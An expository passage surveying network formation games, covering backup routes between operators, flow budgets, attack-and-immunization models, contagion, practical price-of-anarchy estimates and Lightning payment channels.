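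The effect is limited to parts of the network where every operator already has two separate routes, each at most two steps long, to every other operator. At the edge of the network, where small operators have few links, the requirement adds links.

The price of anarchy also depends on which operators need backup routes to which others. Suppose that all operators need a backup route to the major ones only. If every minor operator has a single link to the same major operator, each wants a second link to the core. The other major operators would pay c_A for such a link and save only one step, so they refuse when c_A is above 1. The network is stable, but the minor operators' costs are infinite, and so is the price of anarchy. If everyone needs a backup route to everyone, the major operators have their own reason to agree to these links, and the price of anarchy is at most 5c_B/2 when minor operators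 greatly outnumber a large group of major ones.

Payments between operators solve the problem in either case. If a minor operator can compensate a major one for the link, the price of anarchy in large networks is at most 2. Meirom and colleagues conclude that, for a designer, making the requirement mutual matters more than making failures rarer. The infinite ratio depends on an infinite penalty for lacking a backup route. With a large but finite penalty, the loss would be finite too.

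### The comparison with Internet data

Few of these games have been compared with a real network. In *Strategic Formation of Heterogeneous Networks*, Meirom, Mannor and Orda (2016) used monthly snapshots, from January 2006 to October 2008, of the links between autonomous systems, reconstructed from the routing updates that these systems send one another. They treated the top 100 systems in a ranking by CAIDA, an Internet research organization, as the major operators. To study trends over time, they compared these with the next 2,000 in the ranking.

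The model predicts a clique of major operators. In January 2006, the top 100 operators had 23 percent of all possible links among themselves. This was about ten times the 2.4 percent in random connected groups of 100, but far from a clique.

With payments, the model also predicts that minor operators get closer to the core as the number of major operators grows. The average distance from the next 2,000 systems to the nearest of the top 100 started at about 1.26 steps and fell by roughly 0.003 steps a month. The average length of the shortest cycle through a major and a minor operator also fell. Meirom and colleagues would have expected the distance to the core to rise under preferential attachment, a standard model in which newcomers tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

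Two further tests concern backup routes more directly. One compares how many separate routes minor operators have to the core with how many links they have. On average, they had more than 95 percent as many routes as links, and this share rose over time, so nearly every link gave a minor operator another separate route.

The other test counts two patterns that appear in the model when operators join one at a time and need backup routes:

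- In a double star, two linked centres have several neighbours in common. It forms when the operators in a remote region all link to the same two gateways. The data contained 28,800 cases with at least two common neighbours. Random networks in which every node had as many links as in the data contained 5,800 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,300.
- In entangled cycles, each newcomer links to the two operators that joined just before it, because they charge the least for a link. The data contained 27.7 million such patterns of four operators, compared with 1.3 million in the random networks, with a standard deviation of 0.8 million.

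Chance and the number of links per operator can't explain differences this large. Geography might, since operators in the same city have many possible partners in common whether or not they want a backup. Meirom and colleagues describe reliability as only one of the factors. There is no random network to compare the 95 percent figure with, and links to different partners often lead to the core by separate routes anyway. The study did not estimate link prices or δ, so it supports the predicted shapes but doesn't test whether the price of reliability on the Internet is below 1.

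### A budget for separate routes

One backup route is enough to survive a single link failure, but the players in *Flow-Based Network Creation Games* (Echzell, Friedrich and colleagues, 2020) want as many routes as they can get, for bandwidth as well as safety. Each player has a budget of k units of capacity to spend on links to any other players, and can put several units on the same link. Links carry traffic in both directions, and their length doesn't matter.

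The flow between two players is the most traffic that the network can carry between them. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, it equals the smallest total capacity of links whose removal would separate them. If every link has a capacity of one unit, the flow is the maximum number of routes between them that share no link.

In the minimum-flow version, all players want to raise the smallest flow between any two players. If two choices give the same minimum, a player prefers the one that gives it a flow above the minimum to more players. In the average-flow version, each player maximizes its own average flow to the others. Social welfare is the smallest flow in the first version and the players' average flow in the second, so both ratios divide the optimal welfare by the equilibrium welfare.

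The optimum is 2k in both versions. The players buy nk units of capacity in total and each unit has two ends, so players have 2k units attached on average. The flow to a player can't exceed the capacity attached to that player. A ring in which every link has k units reaches this limit, since traffic can go in both directions.

This ring is also an equilibrium. If a player moved a unit away from its neighbour, the neighbour would have only 2k − 1 units, so the flow between them would fall. The player's flow to each of the others could not rise, because the player still has only 2k units. An equilibrium therefore always exists, and the price of stability is 1. The same reasoning applies to any network with a flow of 2k between every pair of players, such as one made of k rings that run through the players in different orders.

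The price of anarchy in the minimum-flow version is exactly 2k/(k + 1). It is 1.33 for k = 2 and 1.82 for k = 10, and never reaches 2. The proof of the upper bound has three steps.

1. In an equilibrium, all players spend their whole budget, because an extra unit always helps. The network therefore has nk units.
2. Some group of players has a flow of at least k + 1 within the group. Otherwise, one could keep splitting the network by removing at most k units at a time until every player was alone. This takes n − 1 splits and removes at most k(n − 1) units, which would leave k units with no two players to connect.
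3. Suppose that k units or fewer connect two parts of the network. The well-connected group is in one part. One of its members could move a unit from a link within the group to a player in the other part. Its flow to the group would stay above k, and its flow to the other part would improve. In an equilibrium, all flows are therefore at least k + 1.

In the average-flow version, the price of anarchy is below 2 but can come close to it. In an example with 101 players and k = 5, five players form a ring with five units on each link, and each of the other 96 buys one unit to each ring player. The flow between any two ring players is 106, but an outer player has only five units attached to it, so all its flows are 5. A ring player who moved a unit from a ring neighbour to an outer player would gain one unit of flow to the outer player and lose one to the neighbour, for no net gain. The average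 flow is 5.2, compared with 10 in the optimum, so the ratio is 1.92.

Echzell and colleagues conclude that no outside coordination is necessary. The low ratio is partly due to the fixed budget. When players choose how much to spend, they may refuse links that would mostly benefit others, as the major operators do in Meirom and colleagues' game. In Echzell and colleagues' game, players spend their whole budget, so they can only go wrong by spending it on the wrong links.

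### Which failures each game covers

*Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (2025) groups Chauhan's and Meirom's games with those in which players seek a central position, and lists the flow game separately. This difference affects which failures the networks can withstand. The table assumes that every player in the game of Meirom and colleagues needs a backup route to every other player, and that players in the flow game maximize the smallest flow.

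| Game | Loss of one link | Loss of one player | Loss of several links | Long detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauhan and colleagues | Stays connected | Can split | Can split | Players pay the expected length |
| Meirom and colleagues | Stays connected | The rest stay connected | Can split | Players pay in proportion to δ |
| Echzell and colleagues | Stays connected if k units or fewer are lost | Can split | Stays connected if k units or fewer are lost | Free |

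The doubled star survives the loss of any single link, but if its centre fails, no two of the remaining players can reach each other. Doubling a link also protects less if both cables run through the same trench, because one accident could cut both. That game leaves out this case, since its adversary cuts only one link at a time.

The flow game has the same weakness on a larger scale. Echzell and colleagues' worst equilibrium for the minimum flow contains a player whose k + 1 units all lead to one neighbour. If that neighbour fails, or if all the units are in one cable that fails, the player is cut off however large k is. The best equilibrium can have long routes. With 100 players and k = 5, the ring carries ten units between any two players, but some pairs are 50 steps apart. Five different rings would spread the units over more cables at no extra cost.

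Only the game of Meirom and colleagues guarantees a route around a failed player. In its best stable network, every minor operator links to two major ones. If there are only two major operators, this is the two-hub network that costs less than the doubled star in the game of Chauhan and colleagues. With 11 players, it has one link fewer than the doubled star, and the other ten players stay connected if either hub fails.

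## Attacks that spread from node to node

In the games so far, a failure destroys only one link or one player. A computer virus spreads along links, so a link that gives a player access to others also exposes that player to their infections. Players may therefore refuse even a free link, and may want to pay for protection.

Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization*, add both considerations to Bala and Goyal's attack-free game, in which players only want to reach as many others as possible. Each player can buy links without anyone's consent at a price of α each, and can buy immunization at a price of β. Player v's payoff is

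payoff(v) = E[R(v)] − α · |S(v)| − β · y(v),

where y(v) is 1 if v is immunized and 0 if not. R(v) is the number of players, including v itself, that v can reach after the attack, or 0 if the attack destroys v. E[R(v)] is its expected value.

The attack starts at one unprotected player and spreads along links between unprotected players. It destroys every player it reaches, and these players make up the starting player's region. Immunized players survive the attack and stop it from passing through them.

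### Three attackers

Goyal and colleagues study three rules for choosing the target, and the players know the rule when they build:

- The largest-region attacker ("maximum carnage") destroys the largest unprotected region, choosing at random if several tie.
- The random attacker starts at a random unprotected player, so it hits a region with a probability proportional to its size.
- The greatest-loss attacker ("maximum disruption") destroys the region whose loss leaves the lowest social welfare.

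A line of seven players shows that the attack that destroys the most players can differ from the one that lowers welfare the most. The third and fifth players are immunized, so the unprotected regions are a pair at each end and a single player in the middle. A connected group of s survivors adds s² to the welfare, because each member reaches s players. Destroying an end pair leaves five connected players, who add 25. Destroying the middle player leaves two groups of three, which together add 18.

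| Attacker | Hits the left pair | Hits the middle player | Hits the right pair | Expected welfare before prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest region | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 25 |
| Random | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 23.6 |
| Greatest loss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |

The greatest-loss attacker is the hardest to analyse because a single new link can change its target. *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, by Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, gives an example with 25 players in three separate groups. Two groups have seven unprotected players each. In the third, an unprotected player k is the only connection between eight players on one side and an immunized player i with one companion on the other. Destroying k leaves groups of 8, 7, 7 and 2, whose squared sizes sum to 166, while destroying a group of seven leaves groups of 11 and 7, whose squared sizes sum to 170. The attacker therefore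 destroys k, which leaves i connected only to its companion.

If i buys a link to one of the groups of seven, destroying k would leave groups of 9, 8 and 7, worth 194, so the attacker destroys the newly linked group instead. Player i then reaches 11 players. It would pay almost 9 for this link, even though the link causes the group's destruction, and the seven players in the group cannot refuse it.

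### Few links, and no cycles inside a region

Under threat of attack, players build only a limited number of spare links. With n ≥ 4 players, an equilibrium has at most 2n − 4 links, compared with n − 1 in a tree. Goyal and colleagues prove this for every attacker that treats two networks alike when each possible attack would leave every player with the same connections in both, a condition that all three attackers above meet.

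An attack destroys either all of an unprotected region or none of it, so a link that closes a cycle inside a region is useless, and every region is a tree. If we shrink each region to a single node, an attack removes at most one node. A chord of a cycle in the shrunken network is also useless. If both its ends survive, at least one side of the cycle still connects them, and if one end is destroyed, the chord connects nothing. Its owner would drop it, so the shrunken network has no chords, like the equilibria in Kliemann's game.

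Removing nodes with at most two links, one at a time, until four nodes are left removes at most 2(n − 4) links. Four nodes without a chord have at most four links, so the total is at most 2n − 4. Until four nodes are left, there is always a node with at most two links to remove. If every remaining node had three or more, then by a theorem of Wolfgang Mader, some two linked nodes would also be connected by two other routes with no node in common, which would make their link a chord.

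Some equilibria reach this limit. In one example with eight players, α = 0.1 and β = 4, two unprotected hubs each own links to the six other players, who are all immunized. This network has 12 links, or 2 · 8 − 4. The largest-region attacker destroys one of the hubs, and the other keeps everyone else connected. Buying immunization would raise a hub's expected reach from 3.5 to 7, but this gain of 3.5 is less than the price of 4.

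### What a non-trivial equilibrium excludes

When α is above 1, the empty network is an equilibrium, as it can be without attacks. Each player survives with probability 1 − 1/n and reaches only itself, so the welfare is n − 1. With a thousand players, the welfare is 999, while a good network achieves nearly a million. The price of anarchy over all equilibria therefore grows without limit as n grows.

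The welfare results cover only non-trivial equilibria, which have at least one link and at least one immunized player. This excludes the empty network and also networks in which players form links but nobody immunizes. For example, 999 players can form 333 unprotected groups of three. A link between two groups would create the largest region, which would then certainly be attacked. Each player reaches at most three players, counting itself, so the total over all players is below 3,000. This equilibrium requires a very high immunization cost. At α = 1, a player would gain by immunizing and linking to all the other groups unless β were about 661 or more. Goyal and colleagues regard prices that grow with the number of players as unnatural, and their welfare bounds assume that α and β stay fixed as n grows.

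A star with an immunized centre is a good non-trivial equilibrium. Suppose there are 1,000 players, α = β = 2, and the outer players buy the links. The attack destroys one outer player, and the other 999 players stay connected. The welfare is 999² − 999 · 2 − 2 = 996,001. Without an attack, any tree with no immunized players would achieve 998,002. No outer player buys immunization, because it would cost 2 and avoid an expected loss of only 1.

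### The first bound and what it hides

Goyal and colleagues proved that non-trivial equilibria have welfare of at least n² − O(n^(5/3)) against the largest-region and random attackers. They first show that such a network is connected and that an attack destroys only one player. If a target region had several members, a player at its edge would gain by replacing a link inside the region with one to an immunized player.

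The remaining danger is an attack on a cut node, a player whose loss disconnects others. Goyal and colleagues call a cut node heavy if losing it would leave no connected group containing all but a share of order n^(−1/3) of the players. If the attack were likely to hit a heavy node, an immunized player would buy a link around it, so the total probability of hitting one is also of order n^(−1/3). Multiplying n² by either the share of players left out or this probability gives a loss of order n^(5/3).

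Since n^(5/3) is small compared with n², the price of anarchy for non-trivial equilibria tends to 1. But the n² term appears only because the model gives each player a benefit of 1 for every player they reach. Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich point out that the term would vanish if players instead lost 1 for every player they could not reach.

For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, a loss of order n^(5/3) is 100,000 and a loss of order n is 1,000. Out of a million, these leave 900,000 and 999,000. Both results look good, but the first loss is a hundred times the second, and with a million players it would be ten thousand times the second. If we measure costs instead, the optimum is of order n, because connecting everyone takes n − 1 links. The first bound would therefore allow the cost ratio to grow as n^(2/3), while a loss of order n would keep it below a constant.

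### Closing the gap

Doubez and colleagues proved that the loss is indeed O(n) for all three attackers if α and β are fixed and above 1. For the largest-region and random attackers, they put an upper bound on the chance that an attack separates two given players.

1. If anyone is unprotected, at least n/(2β) players are. With fewer, each would face a higher risk, and one who would otherwise stay connected to at least half the network would gain by buying immunization. The attack therefore hits any given player with probability at most 2β/n.
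2. A route between two immunized players passes at most 2α + 1 unprotected cut nodes. If there were more, a direct link between the two ends would raise their expected reach by more than 2α in total, so at least one of them would gain by buying it.
3. An immunized player loses contact with a given survivor only if the attack hits one of these few cut nodes. It therefore expects to lose at most 2 + 4β(α + 1) players, however large the network is.

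At α = β = 2, this limit is 26 players. With 1,000 players, the welfare is at least 974² − 1,996 · 2 − 1,000 · 2 = 942,684, even if spending on links and immunization is as high as possible.

The case of the greatest-loss attacker requires a different proof because a new link can change the attacker's target. Goyal and colleagues obtained a bound only for connected equilibria and left the general case open. Doubez and colleagues show that all large non-trivial equilibria are connected.

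They first prove that this attacker can threaten a cut node in a group with an immunized player only if the whole game has at most (α + β + 2)(3α + 2β) players, which is 60 when α = β = 2. In larger games, no player is isolated, because an isolated player would gain by linking to an immunized one. The players then form at most α + β + 2 separate groups.

Suppose there are at least two groups. A central player in the second-largest group could immunize itself and link to an immunized player in the largest group. This would cost at most α + β and add at least half the largest group to its expected reach, so in an equilibrium the largest group has at most 2(α + β) players. At α = β = 2, that allows at most six groups of eight, or 48 players, which contradicts the assumption that there are more than 60.

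A large equilibrium is therefore connected, and the attack removes at most one player without disconnecting the others. With 1,000 players at the same prices, the welfare is at least 999² − 1,996 · 2 − 1,000 · 2 = 992,009. The welfare loss is at most 7,991, about twice that of the star.

This guarantee is better than the one for the random attacker, although the greatest-loss attacker tries to do more damage. A random attack rarely hits any particular cut node, so players may tolerate a few cut nodes. The greatest-loss attacker prefers cut nodes to other single players in the same group, which gives players a strong reason to protect them or add links that bypass them. The same proof works for every attacker that minimizes the sum of the surviving groups' weights, provided a group's weight is a convex function of its size and grows at least as fast as the square of that size.

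### An attacker that deters players from linking

Other attackers can do far more harm. Doubez and colleagues designed one that gives each surviving group a score and attacks to minimize the total. A group of one scores 2, and groups of 7, 8, 9 and 10 score 3, 5, 4 and 7, respectively. All other sizes score 0.

Let α = β = 6 in a game with 1,000 players. One immunized player is the centre of four arms with two unprotected players each, and the other 991 players are isolated. Hitting an isolated player gives a total score of 1,984 and hitting an arm gives 1,985, so the attacker hits an isolated player.

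An isolated player might want to link to the centre, to reach up to nine others. But the group would then have ten members, and the scores would change:

| Target after the newcomer links to the centre | Total score |
|---|---|
| The newcomer | 1,984 |
| One of the four arms | 1,985 |
| Another isolated player | 1,985 |

The newcomer becomes the only target and is certain to be destroyed. If it linked to an arm instead, the attacker would destroy both the arm and the newcomer. If it also bought immunization, it would pay 12 to reach at most ten players. So nobody joins, and the network is an equilibrium with a welfare of n + 17, or 1,017 for a thousand players.

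The attack destroys a single isolated player. Nearly all of the welfare loss comes from links that players are afraid to build, which is how this attacker leaves less welfare than the one that tries to minimize it. This attacker's scores follow no natural pattern, and Doubez and colleagues leave open which kinds of scoring lead to low welfare.

### Whether players avoid the empty network

The bounds for non-trivial equilibria help only if players reach one. Goyal and colleagues simulated 50 players facing the largest-region attacker. They started from random networks in which players had five links on average, and let each player in turn make the best change involving at most one added link, one dropped link and a change of immunization. The process settled quickly, but the outcome depended on the prices:

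- At α = β = 2, some players bought immunization early on, and the number of links levelled off near the 49 needed to connect everyone.
- At α = β = 6, some runs recovered after a few players immunized themselves, and others ended in the empty network.
- At α = β = 10, nobody ever bought immunization and every run ended in the empty network.

A star with an immunized centre would be an equilibrium even at the highest of these prices, α = β = 10, and would give the 50 players an average payoff of 38, compared with 0.98 in the empty network. The players did not reach it because each dropped links before anyone had a reason to become an immunized hub.

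When players immunize, they tend to gather around a few hubs. In 200 simulations with 100 players, α = 0.5 and β = 2, the best-connected player had on average 15.8 times as many links as the average player. That player was immunized every time, although only 23 percent of all players were.

Goyal and colleagues also had 118 students play the game in a university course, with α = 5 and β = 20. Each student's grade for the assignment was their payoff. For about half an hour, they could talk quietly in small groups and make non-binding promises. Most ended up linked to one of two immunized hubs, which were also linked to each other. The largest unprotected regions were two groups of three, so each had a 1/2 probability of being destroyed. When Goyal and colleagues had a computer improve the players' choices one at a time, only 15 of the 118 changed anything before the network reached an equilibrium.

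Both students who became hubs had planned to do so. One wanted everybody to join, while the other expected to leave out part of the class and still get a decent grade. The students could talk and agree on whom to link to, which the simulated players could not do. But this was a single session, and Goyal and colleagues had chosen prices at which their simulations usually reached a good network without conversation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether talking would also help players reach a good network at prices where the simulations collapse.

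### Infection that may not cross a link

In *Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread* (Chen, Jabbari and colleagues, 2019), the attack starts at a random player and crosses each link with probability p. Players cannot buy immunization. If p were 1, an attack would destroy any connected network completely, but when p is below 1, connected networks can be equilibria.

The damage depends on the shape of the network. In a large star, the attack almost always starts at an outer player and spreads to the centre with probability p. Losing the centre disconnects all the surviving players. At p = 0.6, this happens 60 percent of the time, so the expected welfare is about 0.4n². In a ring, the infection spreads in both directions until it fails to cross a link. At p = 0.6, it destroys four players on average, and the rest remain connected in a line. With 1,000 players, expected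 welfare before link costs is about 400,000 for the star and 992,000 for the ring.

Since the star can be an equilibrium, we cannot guarantee welfare of n² − o(n²) in every equilibrium of this game, even if we exclude the empty network. Chen and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. In any large enough equilibrium with at least one link, some connected group contains at least a third of all players, and if the number of links is O(n), the welfare is at least a constant fraction of n². The empty network is an equilibrium when α is at least 1, so the price of anarchy over all equilibria is Θ(n), while the price of stability is Θ(1).

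Chen and colleagues show that an equilibrium network has at most O((n log n)/p) links. In any denser network, some part would be so well connected that an infection of one member would almost certainly reach all the others. A link on a cycle in that part would be useless, because either the whole part dies or its members can reach each other without the link. They know of no equilibrium with more than O(n) links. If none exists, the welfare guarantee covers every equilibrium that has a link.

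### When every link pays

*Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk* (Blume, Easley and colleagues, 2011) studies contagion among parties such as banks, whose transactions bring a profit but can also pass on a default. Each player earns a fixed amount a from each of its links, and a link forms only if both players agree to it. Once the network has formed, each player fails independently with a small probability q, and each failure spreads across each link with a small probability p. Players cannot buy protection, and a player that fails loses all its profits and suffers a further loss.

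The critical number of links per player is about 1/p. At p = 0.01, a player with 80 links passes a failure on to at most 0.8 others on average, so a chain of failures dies out after about five players. With 120 links, the average can be 1.2, and a chain may keep growing until it infects a large part of the network.

Blume and colleagues measure a network by the payoff of its worst-off player. They assume that links are worth forming when risk is low but not when a partner is sure to fail. The worst-off player receives slightly more than a/p, the profit from 1/p links, in the best networks, but at most a small fraction of a/p in very large stable networks.

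The loss arises because a new link benefits only the two players it joins, while the risk it adds falls on everyone who might catch a failure through it. If two unlinked players both have room for another link, at least one must already be so likely to fail that the other refuses. In a stable network, the low-risk players with room for more links must therefore all be linked to one another. Since the number of links per player is limited, a very large network has players far from this group. For all these distant players to earn a reasonable payoff despite the risk, each would need more than 1/p links. But then failures would spread so widely that some of them would be better off with no links.

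Separate groups can contain the damage. Blume and colleagues show that if players form cliques with slightly more than 1/p links each, everyone can receive more than a/p, which is impossible in a large network with randomly chosen partners. Suppose p = q and, just above the threshold, 2 percent of players belong to the large cluster through which failures spread. In a clique, a player typically fails only if both it and the initial failure are in that cluster, which has a probability of about 0.04 percent. In a very large random network, the cluster almost certainly contains an initial failure, so a player's probability of failing is about 2 percent.

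### Which assumptions matter

| | Goyal and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Blume and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where failure starts | One unprotected player | One random player | Each player with probability q |
| How it spreads | Through the whole unprotected region | Across each link with probability p | Across each link with probability p |
| Protection | For sale | None | None |
| Benefit | 1 per player reached | 1 per player reached | a per direct link |
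| Guarantee or limit | Total welfare at least n² − O(n) in non-trivial equilibria | Total welfare at least a constant fraction of n² with O(n) links | Worst-off player gets a small fraction of the best possible |

The last row compares different measures, so a low payoff for one player in Blume and colleagues' game does not by itself mean that the total payoff is low.

The most important difference between these games is the value of an extra link. In the two reachability games, a link to someone a player can already reach is useful only as insurance, so players soon stop buying links. In Blume and colleagues' game, every extra link brings a benefit, so players keep adding them until the risk is high. Players who want to reach everyone also have a private reason to repair a weak point, because they may lose half the network if it fails. When the links themselves create the danger, reducing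 it means giving some up, which mostly benefits others.

Immunization reduces the loss from order n² to order n. Without it, even a single infection can break up a star. The O(n) bounds also depend on there being only one attack. If 1 percent of the outer players in an immunized star of 1,000 failed independently, about 990 players would remain connected and the loss would be roughly 20,000, and this loss grows as n².

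Requiring consent for a link may matter less if only one end pays. Goyal and colleagues considered a version in which a player can block, at no cost, a link that someone else has bought. In equilibrium nobody blocks a link, and their bounds still hold. They did not extend the results to links that both ends must pay for, because most of their proofs rely on changes that one player can make alone. In Kliemann's bilateral game, requiring both ends to pay was enough to make the price of anarchy grow with n.

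The price of anarchy also depends on who chooses the links. Goyal and colleagues report that it is bounded if a planner chooses them and the players decide only whether to immunize. It becomes unbounded when the players choose both, because they can then end up with no links at all.

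## Applying the ratios to a real network

Suppose 1,000 operators want short routes to one another, and each can build links without permission. A link costs 5,000 euros a month. Each step on a route adds 2 milliseconds, and each millisecond of delay in reaching another operator costs 10 euros a month in lost business. Each step therefore costs 20 euros a month, so the link price is α = 5,000/20 = 250. If a millisecond costs 1 euro instead, a step costs 2 euros and α is 2,500.

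At α = 250, the optimum is a star that costs 999 · (1,998 + 250) = 2,245,752 units of 20 euros, or about 45 million euros a month. The shortcut argument shows that an equilibrium has a diameter of at most 31, so the price of anarchy is at most 32.

The link price α = 2,500 is above 2n, so every equilibrium is a tree and costs less than five times the optimum. For these values of α and n, the centroid argument lowers the limit to 14,500/4,498, or about 3.2 times the optimum. The diameter argument alone would give a limit of 101 times the optimum.

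### Why the stronger theorems don't help here

Demaine and colleagues' counting argument gives a bound that grows much more slowly than √α, but it does not improve on 32 for this network. Because n/α is only 4, the guaranteed number of nearby players grows slowly and exceeds half the network only at 282 steps. The version for link prices close to n guarantees more than half the network at 56 steps, which is still more than 31. Their bound that does not depend on n is about 1,142.

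A bound written as O(1) or 2^O(√log n) omits its constant, so it can't be evaluated for 1,000 players. To get a number, the evaluator has to find the explicit bounds in the proofs, substitute n and α, and use the smallest result.

That limit can change sharply between nearly equal link prices. It is 90 just below α = 2,000 and about 3 just above, because the proof that every equilibrium is a tree applies only above that value. The operators' behaviour need not change there. If a millisecond could cost anything from 1 to 10 euros, the evaluator should report the highest limit in that range, which is 90.

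With a map of the existing network, the evaluator can also calculate its actual cost. If the operators have 4,000 links and are three steps apart on average, the network costs 1,000,000 + 2,997,000 = 3,997,000, or 1.78 times as much as the star. This ratio holds whether or not the network is an equilibrium. The limit of 32 is an upper bound on the ratio the network could reach if the operators kept rebuilding until nobody wanted to change anything.

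### Operators who never settle

Players may never reach an equilibrium. In the game where one random link fails, Chauhan and colleagues found a cycle of networks with ten players at α = 10.3 that returns to the first network after six moves. In each network, only one player can lower its cost, and it has only one way to do so, so changing the order of moves cannot break the cycle.

The star with doubled links is an equilibrium at this price, but players who start anywhere on the cycle never reach it. So a proof that equilibria exist, or that they have low cost, gives no information about the cost of the networks these players use.

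In a network that cycles instead of reaching equilibrium, the same links would keep disappearing and coming back while prices and traffic stayed steady. The evaluator should then use the average cost over the cycle instead of the equilibrium cost. A fee for changing a link stops the cycle if it exceeds the gain from at least one move in the cycle, so minimum contract terms can help a network settle.

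### Moves that are hard to find

An equilibrium also requires every player to find any change that would lower its cost. This is NP-hard in the basic game, and Chauhan and colleagues proved that it stays NP-hard when a random link fails. In that version, when link prices are close to 1, a newcomer does best to link to the smallest connected group that contains two neighbours of every node outside it. Chauhan and colleagues also showed that finding the best exchange of several links is W[2]-hard, so even a small limit on the number of links probably does not make the problem easy.

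The attack game of Goyal and colleagues is easier. Against the largest-region attacker, a player can compute its best response in polynomial time.

A practical test for the 1,000 operators is to try changing one link at a time. An operator with five links, all its own, has 994 ways to add one, 5 ways to drop one and 4,970 ways to swap one. That is 5,969 options, whereas the number of possible sets of links has 301 digits. In the basic game, if no operator gains from any single change, the network is already close to a Nash equilibrium.

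This test can mislead in other games. *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) studies players who pay α for each link plus 1 for every player more than two steps away. For α between 1 and 2, networks that withstand any one change can cost on the order of n times the optimum.

A short diameter doesn't show that a network is efficient in that game either. Every equilibrium has a diameter of at most 3, yet the price of anarchy grows at least as fast as log(n/α), because players can end up with far too many links. An evaluator who changes the usage cost therefore has to check whether the diameter still limits the total cost.

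### Operators who see only part of the network

The limit of 32 assumes that every operator knows the whole network. Cord-Landwehr's *Selfish Network Creation* reports that the price of anarchy rises sharply if players know only the part within k steps of them, because they overlook many profitable links.

A ring of 1,000 operators at α = 250 shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each operator owns the link to the next one clockwise, sees two steps in each direction, and makes a change only if it is certain to gain. It has three kinds of change to consider:

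- A new link to an operator two steps away would cost 250, and the only certain saving is 1.
- Dropping its own link might cut it off from everyone on that side.
- Moving that link one operator further would bring one visible operator a step closer and put another a step farther away.

Nobody changes anything, and the ring costs 250,250,000, about 111 times as much as the star.

To remedy this, Cord-Landwehr lets players try every change of a single link and see how it affects their costs. The limits are then close to those for full knowledge, even if players see only a few steps away. In the ring, a trial link to the operator two steps away would bring 499 operators one step closer for a price of 250, so its buyer would keep it.

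If routes are longer than the diameter limit and nobody is building shortcuts, poor information is a likely cause. Operators could then share route measurements or offer one another temporary links.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Even if all these assumptions hold, the worst equilibrium may be rare. *The Calculation and Simulation of the Price of Anarchy* (Lichter, Griffin and Friesz, 2018) compares worst and typical outcomes in a game without distances. Each player has a target number of links, and its cost is the difference between that target and the number it has. Both players must agree to a link. The optimum often costs 0, so the paper defines the price of anarchy as a difference in cost instead of a ratio.

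They find the worst pairwise stable network with an integer program, an optimization method that works with whole-number choices. For ten players who each want five links, they report a worst loss of 6, with two players each three links short. But the loss can be 8 if two players are linked only to each other, leaving each four links short, while the other eight have five links each among themselves and refuse any more.

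For 100 players, the results come from simulation. Seventy-five players wanted one link each, and the rest wanted between two and eight. Each run started without links and repeatedly added a random link between two players who both wanted more, until no such pair was left. In 100 runs, most players got the number of links they wanted. The player who wanted eight ended up two short in the median run.

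The worst possible total loss is 14. It occurs when the four players who want 8, 7, 6 and 5 links are linked only to one another, with three links each, and everybody else is satisfied. The simulation could have produced this network, but none of the 100 runs did. The largest total loss in those runs was 10, which Lichter and colleagues suggest is the true worst case.

A simulation therefore shows that losses as large as those it finds can occur, but it cannot rule out larger ones. The evaluator should repeat the runs from different starting networks and report the spread of outcomes next to the proven limit. For small cases, it is also worth looking by hand for a worse outcome than the simulation found.

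### Payment channels as a test case

Bitcoin's Lightning Network is a good network to apply these ratios to, because its members choose their own links and much of its structure is public. The Bitcoin blockchain, a shared public ledger, handles at most about seven payments a second, so Lightning moves payments off it. Two users open a channel by locking money in a joint account, and then pay each other by changing how that money is divided. They can also pay others through a chain of channels, and each intermediary may charge a fee.

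Opening a channel costs a blockchain fee, which acts as the link price. Each intermediary adds a fee, so costs rise with distance. Unlike in the basic game, players also earn money by forwarding other people's payments.

*Payment Networks as Creation Games* (2019) presents the first game of this kind. If every intermediary charges the same fee, the path is an equilibrium only when the fee is zero. A small fee leads to a star, a larger one to several stars, and a high one to a complete graph.

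Avarikioti, Heimbach and colleagues (2019), in *Ride the Lightning*, set the price of a channel to 1 and give player v the cost

cost(v) = |S(v)| + b · M(v) + c · Σ (d(v, w) − 1).

The last sum counts the intermediaries on v's routes to all other players, and c is the weight of their fees. M(v) is the number of ordered pairs of other players whose payments v does not forward, and b is the weight of that lost income. If a pair has several shortest routes, v gets credit for the share that pass through it.

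The suggested values for real payment networks are b = 1/(2n) and c = 1/n. With these values, the star is both the optimum and an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. The bound on the price of anarchy in this range is only O(n), which again gives no number for 1,000 players. Finding a best response is also NP-hard.

In this case, the limit is much lower because of how the model counts costs. M(v) measures the income a player fails to earn, which keeps all costs positive but adds a constant of b · n(n − 1)(n − 2) to the social cost of every network. For 1,000 players the constant is 498,501, far more than the rest of the star's cost.

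| Network | Cost with the constant | Compared with the star | Cost without it | Compared with the star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 499,999 | 1 | 1,498 | 1 |
| Path | 665,667 | 1.33 | 167,166 | 112 |
| Clique | 998,001 | 2.00 | 499,500 | 334 |

Neither the path nor the clique is an equilibrium at these weights, but in the table a clique with half a million channels looks only twice as expensive as a star with 999. With the constant included, no connected network can cost more than about 2.3 times the optimum, so a ratio close to 1 is weak evidence of efficiency. An added benefit can hide a loss in the same way when a model counts welfare. The evaluator should remove constants that no player can influence, or report the loss in money.

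### Adding realistic payments and limited capital

*Ride the Lightning* assumes that everyone pays everyone else equally often and that channels never run out of money. In *Lightning Creation Games* (Avarikioti, Lizurej and colleagues, 2023), players instead prefer to pay well-connected nodes, and the chance of paying the node with the k-th most channels is proportional to 1/k^s. The paper also changes the cost of capital, so that players give up the return they could have earned on locked money.

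At s = 2, a player in a network of 1,000 sends about 61 percent of its payments to the best-connected node. *Lightning Creation Games* proves that the star is an equilibrium when s is at least 2 and fees are low enough compared with the cost of a channel. A large ring is never an equilibrium, and neither is a path. Part of the star's stability comes from the payment rule, which makes a node a popular payee simply because it has many channels, so an evaluator with real payment records should use those instead of the rule.

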